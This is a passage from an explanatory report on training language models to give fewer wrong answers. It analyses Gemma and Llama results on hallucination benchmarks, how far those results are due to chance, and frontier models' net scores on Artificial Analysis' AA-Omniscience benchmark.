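| Llama, MedHallu | 22.0 → 19.0 | 67.3 → 64.3 | 10.7 → 16.7 |
| Llama, WebQuestions | 45.0 → 51.7 | 52.0 → 41.3 | 3.0 → 7.0 |
| Llama, HaluEval | 34.0 → 38.0 | 59.7 → 60.7 | 6.3 → 1.3 |

On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, Gemma's improvement came almost entirely from declining to answer more often. Llama also declined more often, but lost one correct answer for every wrong answer it avoided. On WebQuestions, more than half of Llama's reduction in errors came from answering correctly instead. On HaluEval, Llama declined less often and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Averaged over all five tests, wrong answers fell by 2.5 points for Gemma and 3.3 for Llama, while correct answers rose by 0.9 and 2.2 points respectively.

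Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Siddiqui and colleagues describe test sets of 500 questions, but most of the percentages are multiples of one third of a point, which is consistent with 300 questions. With 300 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 4 percentage points if the samples are treated as independent.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the penalty on false answers. On TruthfulQA, removing the whole contrastive loss raised Gemma's wrong answers from 65.9% to 70.0%, or nine more of the 217 questions. This also removed the training on refusals and on correct answers to 600 other TruthfulQA questions. Setting only λ to zero would have been a better test.

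A plain instruction can also make a model decline to answer. Telling Llama to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know cut its wrong answers on MedHallu from 67.3% to 47.3%, far more than the trained prompt did. But its correct answers also fell, from 22.0% to 15.3%.

### Frontier models on a test that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend. It contains difficult closed-book questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

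In November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Scores have since risen a great deal, for different reasons in different models. The number of wrong answers follows from the published figures, and the remainder is questions that the model declined or answered only partly:

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partial (%) | Net score |
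|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |

Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro doubled its predecessor's score. Wrong answers fell by 18 points and correct answers by 1 point, so nearly all of the gain came from declining to answer, mostly on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. An ordinary accuracy score would have shown a small decline.

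Claude Fable 5's record score in June 2026 came from answering more questions correctly rather than from declining to answer more often, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 9% of the questions, so the score reflects two models. Fable 5.1 then answered more questions, but its net score stayed the same because the additional correct and wrong answers cancelled out (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

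Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. This version, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the table probably understates the improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2. Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the roughly 21% of questions it did not get right.

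Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not answer correctly. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model can lower its rate by declining to answer, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not show how much a model knows.

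None of these scores comes with a description of the training loss. Training with a penalty for wrong answers could produce Gemini 3.1 Pro's pattern, but so could changes to its instructions or training data. Researchers at Alibaba, Tencent and Meta have published experiments with the kinds of objective described above, but those experiments do not establish that any company has used such an objective to train a released frontier model.
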